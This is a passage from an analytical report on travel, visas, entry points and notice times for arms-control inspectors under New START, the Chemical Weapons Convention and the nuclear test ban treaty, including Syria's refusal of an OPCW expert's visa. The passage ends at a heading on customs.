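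Eryn MacDonald, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the Russian explanation "disingenuous" in *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* (2022). MacDonald argued that governments could make exceptions to flight bans and visa restrictions in special circumstances, and that a treaty obligation would clearly qualify. MacDonald thought it more likely that Russia did not want American inspectors at its military sites during the war, while the United States was supporting Ukraine.

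Some hard evidence supports the American account. When Washington retaliated in June 2023, it revoked the visas that Russian inspectors and aircrew already held, along with the clearance numbers for their aircraft, which indicates that both had been in place. Russia also never tested the American account by sending a notice and filing a flight plan. If it had, the United States would have had to approve the plan or be seen to break the treaty, and a refusal would have been far stronger evidence for Moscow's case than any statement.

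The Russian complaint, however, was mainly about other countries, and the American answer on that point is less complete. Washington could vouch only for its own visas and airspace. An exception was possible in Canada or Germany, but that does not show that either government had granted one, and the Russian ministry said its enquiries had gone unanswered. The fact sheet's assurance about air routes also dates from seven months after Russia closed its sites, so it is better evidence for March 2023 than for August 2022.

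Solving the transport problem might not have brought the inspectors back. In August 2022 Russia promised to lift the exemption immediately once the two sides had resolved the problems with inspections. By the following February it was demanding more. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) ruled out any concession on the treaty until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy towards Russia". It called American requests for inspections cynical because Ukraine had tried to strike some of the same strategic sites and, in Moscow's view, had done so with American help. By then visas and overflight were a small part of the dispute, and they may never have been the main part.

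### The countries in between

Even if Russia was looking for an excuse, a gap in the treaty gave it a good one. A standing clearance number commits the inspected state to admit the other side's aircraft only to its own airspace. The treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so Norway, Canada and any other state on the route could still refuse passage. A Russian crew could therefore hold a valid American visa and clearance number and still have no lawful way to reach the American border.

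If the aircraft lands on the way for fuel or a night's rest, the people on board may need transit visas in addition to the aircraft's overflight permission. New START set separate deadlines for the host to issue visas and to approve the flight plan, but it set none for other countries.

Having three ways to travel helped with problems such as fog or a mechanical fault, but it gave less protection against a political breakdown because all three depended on the same political relations. The United States had left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, which ended any chance of sharing Open Skies aircraft. The war then closed the usual routes for Russian inspection aircraft and stopped direct airline flights at about the same time. A Russian inspector could presumably still have flown through a country with air links to both sides, but that meant depending on a third government for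 transit.

Russian inspectors could in principle have avoided third countries' airspace by flying from eastern Siberia across the Bering Strait to Alaska and then down the Pacific coast. Their aircraft would have needed enough range for the trip, or permission to refuel in Alaska. As the host, the United States could have added such a route to the treaty's database with 30 days' notice. This would have removed the need for the allies' clearance, but a team based in Moscow would have had a very long journey.

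For the INF Treaty, Washington had obtained written consent from the five allies that hosted its missile sites. New START covered sites in the two countries' own territory, so its negotiators had less reason to approach allies that inspectors would only fly over. A treaty with many members can require all of them to allow transit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but the parties to a two-state treaty need to get separate promises from the countries along the route while relations are good.

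Transit also affected the two sides unequally. American teams set out from Germany and Japan, so they too depended on third countries, but those countries were American allies and had no wish to obstruct them. Although the rules were the same for both parties, in a crisis the one with more allies along the route would keep its access longer, and the other would have a grievance it could use to stop inspections for both.

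### Non-compliance, suspension and expiry

U.S. and Russian officials met in New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle disputes about how to carry out the treaty. The commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo in late November 2022. Russia called the meeting off a day before it was due to begin, as Bugos reported in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022), and then refused to set a new date. The United States had meanwhile made talks on a successor treaty conditional on the return of inspections, as Bugos described in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022).

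On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It found that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the postponed meeting within the 45 days allowed.

Three weeks later, on 21 February, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty had no provision for suspension, as Bugos (2023) pointed out in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Russia promised to stay within the limits on weapons, but on 28 February it stopped sending the data and most of the notifications the treaty required. Bugos quoted the arms control researcher Andrey Baklitskiy, who called the suspension "a political decision" that Moscow had made because relations were bad.

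The United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty. It then withheld its own data, and on 1 June the State Department revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications, and cancelled the standing clearance numbers. The department described these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance. They had little practical effect on Russia, which had not tried to send a team for more than three years. They do show how quickly a host can withdraw standing permissions, since an announcement was enough to end arrangements that had spared inspectors weeks of paperwork since 1988.

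The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how losing inspections made Russia's warhead count less certain. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit during 2024, but it could not rule out a small excess and thought Russia might have been slightly over for parts of the year.

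Inspections would have narrowed this doubt without removing it, as the department acknowledged. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a fraction *f* of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than declared, and that American teams checked ten missiles a year, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false declaration would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^10

If one missile in 20 were overloaded, the chance that inspectors would find one would be about 40% a year. If it were one in 100, the chance would be a little under 10%. A small excess could therefore have gone unnoticed for years even if every inspection had gone ahead. A government considering cheating would still have faced that risk each year until inspections stopped in March 2020.

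Russia continued to refuse inspections throughout 2024. It also refused to convene the commission, so the two governments no longer had a regular forum for discussing flights, visas or other treaty matters. In 2021 they had used the single five-year extension that New START allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after its last inspection.

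## The Chemical Weapons Convention: twelve hours' notice anywhere in the world

New START's travel rules covered two governments that had been inspecting each other for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any of the 193 member states can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection in any other. The negotiators still set the minimum notice at 12 hours, less than in either missile treaty.

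A team can arrive at twelve hours' notice only if the inspected state completed its paperwork long before. Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *General Rules of Verification*, sets out what each member must supply, most of it within 30 days.

### Inspectors accepted by silence

Each member must immediately acknowledge the OPCW's list of proposed inspectors and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing. It need not give a reason. Silence counts as acceptance, but the 30 days start only when the state acknowledges the list, and "immediately" sets no fixed deadline, so a late acknowledgement delays acceptance. The state must acknowledge notice of an actual inspection within an hour.

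A state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, again without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it and can't change a team that the OPCW has already announced. A state that learned of a challenge inspection 12 hours ahead therefore couldn't change who was coming. To keep an inspector off the team, it would have had to object at least 30 days earlier, before it knew who would be on the team.

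These rules offer less protection against a government that rejects inspectors steadily over several years. The government must accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation, and the OPCW's director-general can refer the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that supervises the organisation. But the Council has no deadline for settling the matter. The INF Treaty and New START allowed objections to short-visit inspectors only on a few listed grounds. The Convention's negotiators may have been willing to allow more objections because the OPCW can draw on inspectors from many countries and replace anyone a state rejects.

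Only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections. The director-general picks them from the routine list, but their names go through the same 30-day acceptance procedure again, so a state could accept someone for visits to a declared factory and still refuse that person for a challenge inspection. The team also can't include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state, so the OPCW needs more accepted inspectors than it would take to fill a single team.

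A state must issue visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list or any change to it. The visas must allow repeated entry and last at least two years. The OPCW generally employs inspectors for no more than seven years, so a country that issues two-year visas would need to give an inspector who serves the full seven years four of them. The process starts again for each new inspector in every country that requires a visa.

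### Airports and the countries on the way

Each member must name enough points of entry for a team to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours. In India, every team enters through Delhi, and the Indian side must get it to the site within 12 hours of landing, according to the National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. Every inspection therefore depends on domestic transport, and Indian officials can't work out which region a team will inspect from its choice of airport, as Soviet officials could under the INF Treaty.

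A state can change its points of entry with 30 days' notice. This is much faster than under the missile treaties, but too slow to disrupt an inspection announced 12 hours ahead.

Each member must give the OPCW a standing diplomatic clearance number for aircraft within 30 days of joining. The OPCW files the flight plan for a chartered aircraft under the procedures for civil aircraft, even though the flight carries officials on government business. The host country must provide parking, guards and fuel at the airport and may not charge landing fees. The OPCW pays for the fuel and the guards.

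Members must also facilitate any transit required for an inspection in another country, and their visas must cover transit where necessary. Inspectors passing through have the protections of a diplomat travelling to a posting, and officials may not seize their papers, samples or approved equipment. Norway and Canada had made no such promises to Russia under New START.

This closes much of the gap that Russia complained about in 2022. The standing clearance number covers flights into and out of the country that has the site. A country that the aircraft only flies over has a general duty to help, but no deadline for approving the flight. If it delayed approval for a day, the OPCW could complain of a breach, but the inspection would still be a day late. Countries outside the Convention have no duty to help.

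When one state runs a facility on another's territory, both states must have accepted the inspectors, and the OPCW notifies both at the same time. If the territory belongs to a non-member, the state that runs the facility must do everything necessary to get the inspectors in, and if it fails, it must show that it tried.

### Why a slow equipment check costs the hosts time

Under the Convention, the equipment check and the transfer to the site must both fit within a single time limit, unlike in the simple model of the hours, where a slower check meant a later arrival. The hosts may examine the team's equipment at the point of entry, but only "without prejudice to the prescribed time-frames". On a routine inspection, the limit is 12 hours from when the team lands. If customs officials spend eight of them checking equipment, the escorts have four left to reach the site.

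Without this rule, officials could keep asking for one more test on an unfamiliar instrument, and some of them might be quite sincere.

The equipment check is also narrower than the one under the INF Treaty, in which hosts could argue that an item could be used for spying. OPCW members settle that question together when they approve the list of equipment inspectors may carry. The OPCW then keeps custody of the instruments, protects them against tampering and attaches identifying documents. At the airport, the hosts only need to confirm that each item matches its documents. The OPCW also tells members when it buys new equipment of an approved kind, and it sent three such notices between August 2024 and April 2025.

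The team can still lose an instrument in a dispute, since the hosts may exclude an item that fails the check. The inspectors can then ask to use similar equipment at the site, which the hosts must provide as far as they can. An inspector who suspects the hosts of cheating would have reason to doubt readings from the hosts' equipment.

### From notice to access in 120 hours

Part X of the annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the timetable for a challenge inspection. A government that suspects another may first ask the director-general whether the OPCW is ready to act at once. It then submits a request giving the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. It can withhold the site's location at first, as long as the OPCW can pass it on to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due to land.

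The OPCW can use the interval to assemble its team. Keeping the request secret may be difficult, because it goes to the Executive Council as well as to the director-general. The Council's members are governments, and the suspected state could be a member or be friendly with one.

The notice names the site, so site warning starts before the team lands, whereas under both missile treaties it started afterwards. The table assumes that the OPCW gives the minimum notice and that the hosts take all the time they are allowed. The right-hand column applies to most declared facilities, if the requested area lies within the boundary the state has declared.

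| Step | Undeclared site | Most declared facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives, naming the site | hour 0 | hour 0 |
| Team lands at the point of entry | hour 12 | hour 12 |
| Hosts must have begun recording vehicles that leave the site | hour 24 | hour 24 |
| Latest arrival at the perimeter | hour 48 | hour 36 |
| Latest access to the site itself | hour 120 | hour 39 |

At an undeclared site, the hosts have 36 hours from the team's landing to bring it to the perimeter and 108 hours to let it inside. With the 12 hours of notice, they have 48 hours of warning before inspectors must reach the perimeter and 120 hours (five days) before inspectors must be able to enter. Negotiating the perimeter can take up 72 of those hours. At a declared factory or weapons depot, the boundary is already known, so the hosts have 24 hours to bring the team there and at most three more for the briefing and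 discussion of the inspection plan.

The longest warning thus goes to the sites where surprise matters most. The transfer limits gave nine hours' warning under the INF Treaty and 24 under New START, but neither treaty gave inspectors the right to visit an undeclared site. A government that agrees to let foreigners into any building, even one with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, will want time to hide whatever it may legitimately protect. The Convention allows hosts to remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers before the inspectors see a room.

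The rules on vehicles limit how a cheating host can use the time, but the host doesn't have to record anything that leaves during the first 24 hours after learning the destination. After that, it must keep traffic logs, photographs or video and hand them to the team. Until the inspectors arrive, the accuracy of this record depends on the host's honesty, though a requesting state with satellites could compare it with its own pictures. Once at the perimeter, the inspectors watch the exits themselves and may ask to look inside departing vehicles. However, people and private cars can leave without being searched, so staff could remove anything that fits in a car boot.

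Inspectors can accept a longer wait for chemical weapons than for missiles because chemicals leave traces. While waiting outside, they can sample soil, air and effluent near the perimeter, and once inside they can wipe surfaces for residues. Some evidence from Syria suggests that sampling works long after any warning. In April 2023, when Syria had been dealing with OPCW experts for nine years, the experts took samples at two sites there and found signs of several chemical warfare agents that Syria had never declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2023). The samples pointed to past activity, but the OPCW could not use them to locate any remaining weapons. If a truckload of shells left in the first 24 hours, inspectors might find residues but not the shells.

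### How the flight plan can lengthen the warning

The Convention's negotiators copied the INF Treaty's rule that an inspection aircraft's flight plan is due six hours before the aircraft leaves the last airfield outside the inspected state's airspace, but not the treaty's 16-hour notice period.

Let *L* be the length of the last flight in hours. The OPCW must file the plan at least six hours before take-off, which is *L* + 6 hours before landing. It must also send the notice of inspection at least 12 hours before landing. The inspected state learns that a team is coming from whichever reaches it first, so the minimum warning before the team lands is

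max(12, *L* + 6)

If the last flight takes six hours or less, the OPCW can send the notice first and file the flight plan afterwards, so the warning stays at 12 hours. If the flight takes longer, the OPCW has to file the plan before the notice is due. Under the INF Treaty, the threshold calculated in the same way was ten hours.

| Last flight | Flight plan due before landing | State must approve it before landing | Least warning before landing |
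|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| 9 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 hours | 18 hours | 15 hours | 18 hours |

A flight from the Netherlands to parts of East Asia takes about 12 hours. If the team flew there directly, the host government would see the flight plan, marked as an inspection flight, 18 hours before landing. It would have to approve the flight three hours before anyone had to tell it which site the inspectors wanted to see.

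The early plan doesn't reveal the site, so site warning at an undeclared facility is still at most 48 hours. But the state would have six more hours to alert all its secret sites, and a state with only one would have little need to wait for the notice before alerting it.

The OPCW can avoid this by stopping at a nearer airfield, because the six hours count back from the last departure. Suppose the team flies seven hours to a neighbouring country, spends an hour on the ground and then flies another five, for a total of 13 hours. The OPCW can send the notice one hour after the team leaves the Netherlands and file the plan for the last leg an hour after that. The inspected state gets 12 hours' warning instead of 18, and the team arrives only an hour later than on a direct flight.

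This works only if the neighbouring country lets the aircraft land and keeps quiet about it. If that country is a party to the Convention, it has a duty to help with the transit. The team could also take a scheduled airline flight, for which the OPCW files no flight plan, if one leaves at the right time and the inspectors can bring their equipment.

### What members have actually supplied

The Convention's travel rules were written for challenge inspections, but no member had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there has been no public sign of a request since. Members have preferred missions arranged case by case, in countries including Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 France and other members jointly requested clarification, a milder procedure under the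 same article of the Convention, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

The OPCW does publish how many members have made the standing arrangements that a challenge inspection would need. These are the figures for 31 May 2025:

| Arrangement | States that supplied it | States that did so in part | States that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for repeated entry | 144 | 29 | 20 |
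| Points of entry | 142 | none | 51 |
| Standing clearance number | 51 | 43 | 99 |
| Radio frequencies for the team | 86 | none | 107 |

The 144 states in the first row include some that had only promised visas, and some that require none from inspectors travelling on a United Nations laissez-passer, a travel document for international officials. Another 29 issued visas for a year or less. Of the 43 states with partial arrangements for aircraft, 15 issued a clearance number renewed every year, and 28 had explained how to get one quickly if needed. Subtracting the states with any aircraft arrangements from the membership leaves 99, just over half, that had apparently supplied nothing for aircraft.

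A chartered aircraft can arrive on 12 hours' notice only if all these arrangements are in place at once. At most 51 states, about one in four, have both a permanent clearance number and all the other arrangements in place. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those 51 may have neglected their visas or points of entry. Including states that renew their clearance numbers each year would raise the maximum to 66.

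Most of this looks like neglect rather than obstruction. A small country with no chemical industry may have gone years without a visit, and a missing clearance number matters only when a chartered flight needs it. The OPCW still carries out routine inspections, often with more notice and on ordinary airlines. But it has warned in successive reports that the gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly, and it has no obvious way to make governments complete the paperwork. If a state that had never supplied a number started the process only in a crisis, it would be hard to tell whether it was stalling or unprepared.

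The OPCW has suggested that countries that require visas could agree to waive them for a challenge inspection. It would also like more agreements with governments that can provide aircraft at short notice, since charter aircraft may not be available and airlines may stop flying to an area of conflict.

The organisation's own preparations are more complete. A situation centre supports teams around the clock, and equipment for short-notice missions is kept at the Centre for Chemistry and Technology. In December 2024, ten people practised setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic, and 16 attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. In May 2025, 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. These exercises are good evidence that inspectors know what to do at a site, but because the update reports no deployment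 times for them, they are weak evidence that a team could get there on time.

The seven-year limit on staff service makes the job harder by removing experienced people just as they become most useful. In November 2024 the members allowed the director-general to rehire former inspectors. Money is now a problem too. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its share.

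### Syria and the expert without a visa

The best-documented refusal under the Convention concerned one person. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW doubted that the declaration was complete, and in 2014 it set up the Declaration Assessment Team, a group of experts who held technical meetings with Syrian officials, interviewed people from the weapons programme, visited sites and took samples. These consultations were arranged in advance and did not depend on surprise, but the team had to be able to enter Syria.

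Between April 2014 and February 2021, the team held 24 rounds of consultations. The Syrian government amended its declaration 17 times as a result of the OPCW's work, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). It admitted that it had left out another production facility, four research sites and several thousand munitions. Twenty of the 24 problems the team had raised were still open in 2023.

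On 30 April 2021 the OPCW asked to hold the next round from 18 May. Syria did not reply until 16 August, when it offered dates in October. On 3 September Syria said that it had not approved visas for the whole team, and it later confirmed that it was refusing one member, the team's technical lead, who had visited Syria many times over the previous seven years. The OPCW asked it to reconsider, and on 23 September Syria refused again. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) describes the exchange.

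The OPCW replied that Syria had no right to choose the organisation's experts, and that the team would not travel without all its members. Under the Convention's ordinary rules, Syria could have objected to a listed inspector in writing, without a reason, and waited 30 days. But it had accepted stricter duties under a 2013 UN Security Council resolution, which required it to give "immediate and unfettered access" to people whom the OPCW designated. As with Russia's exemption of its missile bases, a strong legal argument did not get inspectors into the country.

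Syria also delayed other visas by not answering requests. The OPCW kept an officer at a command post in Damascus to support its missions, and in July and August 2021 it asked three times for a visa for the officer's replacement. Syria did not answer. The officer left as planned on 11 August, and for three weeks only support staff from the UN Office for Project Services remained. The same thing had happened that spring. The delays affected the planning of three kinds of mission, without Syria having to refuse any of them. The UN agency's agreement to support the mission was another weak point, because the parties were extending it by only three months at a time.

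### Ways round the refusal

The OPCW first offered to hold a short meeting with Syrian officials in The Hague, while stressing that this could not replace work in Syria. It later proposed a limited round in Beirut. Syria would attend only if the OPCW left the same expert at home, according to an OPCW report forwarded by Guterres (2022) in *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General*. Since nobody needed a Syrian visa to meet in Lebanon, Syria's objection was to the person, and the visa was the most convenient way to act on it at home. The government also made financial and other demands, which the OPCW considered contrary to its obligations.

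In May 2022 the two sides agreed to exchange letters instead. The OPCW expected little from this, because correspondence between 2016 and 2019 had achieved less than visits. That September it sent Syria a list of missing declarations and documents. A year later Syria had supplied none that could help resolve any of the open questions.

The OPCW finally compromised on its demand for a full team. In January and April 2023 it sent several members to do limited work in the country without holding formal consultations. This was a real concession, since a government that can exclude the leading expert has some control over what inspectors find. But the visits produced the samples that showed undeclared warfare agents at two sites, which the OPCW would not have obtained if it had insisted on the full team.

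Delegations from the two sides met in Beirut in June 2023. On 9 October Syria agreed to a new round without conditions, and the full team worked in Damascus from 30 October to 5 November, more than 29 months after the date first proposed. OPCW documents do not explain why Syria agreed. Syria had received no separate penalty for its refusal. The members had already used one of their main sanctions on 21 April 2021, nine days before the OPCW first asked for the new round, when they suspended Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons and failing to declare them.

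Syria still admitted some inspectors during these years. An OPCW team inspected the Barzah research centre near Damascus in September 2022, while the dispute over the expert continued. But Syria never admitted the separate OPCW team that identified who had carried out chemical attacks. The government could therefore point to some cooperation while keeping out the people most likely to cause it trouble. An inspector list alone gives limited protection against this, because a state that has formally accepted an inspector can still withhold the visa.

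### After the change of government

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. On 9 December, the OPCW sent Syria requests about its chemical weapons (OPCW 2024). Qatar represented Syria at the OPCW for a time, and the director-general visited Damascus on 8 February 2025 at the new authorities' invitation (OPCW 2025).

Access improved quickly once Syria's government wanted inspectors in the country. By January 2026 the OPCW had restored its continuous presence, interviewed people from the old programme and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Under Assad, a reported lack of original documents had hampered the team's work.

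Safety became the main cause of delay. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about a location with undeclared items, but the two sides postponed a visit because nobody could guarantee the inspectors' security. The OPCW asked the authorities to guard the items where they were. Syria supplied the information needed for a safe visit on 4 January 2026, and the inspectors then went (OPCW, 2026). By March, further site visits were on hold because of conflict in the region, according to a briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Inspectors with standing visas may still be unable to reach a site safely, even when the host government wants the inspection.

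In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The proposal had 67 sponsors, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. By September the OPCW had resumed inspections and confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Two months later the organisation warned that it might have to pause the destruction work, this time for lack of money.

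## The nuclear test ban treaty: moving a large team and heavy equipment

An INF team could carry its tape measures and cameras by hand. Inspectors looking for signs of a secret nuclear explosion may have to search 1,000 square kilometres of desert or mountain, and they have brought about 150 tonnes of equipment to exercises. Shipping their equipment can take longer than getting permission to enter.

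The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, and several had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). A preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already collects data from monitoring stations worldwide, but it can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Everything known about how its inspectors would travel therefore comes from the treaty text and exercises in countries that invited them.

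### Nine days from request to first work

The inspection rules are in the treaty and Part II of its Protocol, both reproduced in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). A member that suspects a test sends an inspection request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. The request must include a map of the area to be inspected, and that area may be no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection.

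| Step | Latest time after the request |
|---|---|
| Suspected state receives the request, with the map | 6 hours |
| Council decides | 96 hours |
| Inspected state receives notice of the team's arrival | 120 hours |
| Team lands at the point of entry | 144 hours |
| Team and equipment reach the inspection area | 180 hours |
| Inspection work begins | 216 hours |

The formal notice period is only 24 hours, but by then the state may have known the location for days. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the state has 174 hours' warning of the site, a little over a week. At an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the hosts have 48 hours before they must bring the team to the perimeter.

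A week's warning does less harm here because nobody can remove the rock that an underground explosion has cracked and melted. A late team could still find evidence, but less of it, because aftershocks become rarer and the radioactive gases that may seep to the surface decay. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so roughly 30% of it remains after nine days, and each further day removes about 12% of what is left. Argon-37 lasts longer, with a half-life of 35 days.

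CTBTO staff must begin preparing as soon as the director-general confirms that the inspection request is complete, before the Council votes on it. They stop if the Council votes no. Without this rule, they could have as little as 48 hours to prepare between the vote and the deadline for the team to land.

### Permissions that fit the timetable

The rules for inspector lists closely follow those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the rule that a state accepts an inspector if it doesn't object within 30 days. Member governments, as well as the director-general, nominate inspectors, so some of a team's 40 members may have to leave jobs in other countries at a few days' notice. The lists also cover assistants such as interpreters and aircrew.

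The treaty doesn't require standing visas. A state must issue a visa within 48 hours of an accepted inspector's application, or immediately when the team lands. The CTBTO therefore doesn't have to keep visas current in every member country, a task that has left gaps for the OPCW. The visa application also doesn't alert the state to the inspection, since the state has already seen the inspection request. The disadvantage is that inspectors have to apply during the crisis, when a hostile government has the most reason to find something wrong with the form.

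Standing clearance numbers and flight plans also work much as they do for chemical inspections. Because the notice period is 24 hours, though, the flight plan could give earlier warning than the notice only if the last flight took more than 18 hours.

Standing clearance does not cover military aircraft. To use one, the CTBTO must ask the inspected state for separate authorisation to enter its airspace, and the Protocol sets no deadline for the answer. This matters for heavy freight because a government that offered to help move the equipment might well offer a military transport aircraft.

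States must choose their points of entry so that a team can reach any possible inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. The team and its equipment must arrive at the inspection area within 36 hours of landing. If the journey takes the full 24 hours, 12 remain for unloading, the equipment check, the briefing and loading the trucks. As with chemical inspections, a slow equipment check doesn't extend the limit.

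None of these duties applies yet. CTBTO (2013) published a commentary to help governments prepare, with guidance on entry points and clearance numbers, but a state can wait until the treaty binds it. Even then, the CTBTO might have no accepted inspectors to send for about three months, because it has up to 60 days to send out the first inspector list and states have at least 30 more to object.

### Jordan, 2014

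In November 2014 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection beside the Dead Sea in Jordan. The exercise took four years to prepare and involved more than 200 experts and 150 tonnes of specialised equipment, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). Up to 40 people played the inspectors, while others played officials of the fictional state being inspected.

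The launch phase began in Vienna on 3 November, and CTBTO's *IFE14 kicks off* (2014) gives 7 November as the scheduled start of field activities in Jordan. Four days would be well inside the treaty's limits, but it is poor evidence of how fast the freight could move, because the organisers had known the destination long before. Gordon MacLeod, who was helping to plan the exercise, also told a workshop in 2012 that it would not include the full launch phase (Sweeney, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*, 2013).

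That workshop reviewed two smaller rehearsals that tested the early steps more directly. In April 2012, CTBTO staff chose a team and packed and certified equipment, but to save money they called up and flew in few outside inspectors. In September, more than 90 people rehearsed arrival at a point of entry, including the checks on inspectors and equipment. Over seven working days, they moved 65 tonnes and put up 17 tents, with a good deal of help from the Austrian military. The workshop concluded that logistics had improved considerably since the first large exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, but that equipment checking at the base of operations needed more attention.

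Governments lent or gave much of what the inspectors used in Jordan. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* gives an estimated cost of $10.3 million for the exercise, including contributions in kind from nine states and the European Union. But the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) valued those contributions alone at about $10 million. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the estimate left out most of the CTBTO's own costs. Borrowing is sensible for an exercise planned over years, but in a real inspection the CTBTO would have to collect borrowed instruments from several countries within days or do without them.

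### Namibia, 2026

The CTBTO planned to hold its next large exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to its *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. It held the exercise in Namibia instead, from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 experts took part, and some 150 tonnes of equipment travelled by sea and air, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

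The conference poster *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes a plan with the point of entry at Walvis Bay, Namibia's main port, and the base of operations in Swakopmund, a short drive up the coast. Staff in Vienna and at the CTBTO's test centre in Seibersdorf, Austria, supported the team remotely. Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that six days after the official start, teams had begun searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites.

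The exercise brought in more people than the one in Jordan and let the CTBTO try out newer technology and procedures. It changed less as a test of travel, since the tonnage was about the same and the base was close to the entry point. Some of the equipment came by ship, which takes about two weeks or more from northern Europe and would be too slow for a team that had to land within six days. The CTBTO also had time to seek contractors. In April 2026, six months before the start, it invited companies to bid for field support services in Namibia (CTBTO, 2026).

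A poster at the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, described the artificiality of integrated field exercises as unavoidable, partly because the organisers can choose the location. A cheaper and more revealing test of travel might be to give the staff an unexpected destination, load one aircraft and time how long it takes to land there. This would require a country willing to receive the aircraft without advance warning.

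### Packing, certifying and sealing

The CTBTO must maintain and calibrate the equipment it holds permanently, and governments must do the same for any instruments they lend. Before an inspection, the CTBTO certifies that each item has been calibrated, maintained and protected, then attaches seals and documents that officials at the point of entry can check. The inspected state may exclude anything that lacks certification, isn't on the approved list or doesn't fit the inspection mandate. The members will not adopt the approved list until their first conference after the treaty takes effect, so exercises have been held without a final list.

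Seals are much more useful for freight on this scale than for hand luggage. To open every case in a 150-tonne shipment within 12 hours, officials would have to check more than 12 tonnes an hour. They can move faster if they accept an intact seal as evidence that the contents match the certificate. To do that, they have to trust the CTBTO's staff, since the inspected state didn't watch them pack.

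In its October 2025 tender, *Provision of Rapid Deployment Containers on a Call-Off Basis*, CTBTO asked for hard-shelled equipment containers with airworthiness certificates and solid doors that staff could padlock or seal. The doors had to open to at least 180 degrees so that staff could fill the whole container. The supplier was to deliver the containers to Seibersdorf. They also had to work with air cargo handling systems anywhere in the world, which saves time at the airport because a crate of the wrong shape might have to be unpacked and reloaded by hand.

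The containers must also suit onward transport after the flight. VRR, which makes air cargo containers, designed some for the CTBTO without knowing where the next inspection would be or whether the equipment would continue by truck, train, helicopter or ship. It also developed a heavy-duty pallet for items too bulky for a container.

It makes sense to keep tents, cables and tools packed all year and to leave the detectors where technicians can reach them. Keeping everything packed would save the most time, but instruments need recalibrating and batteries need charging. If these are packed, technicians must break the seal each time, do the work, and certify and seal the container again.

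### Customs and dangerous goods

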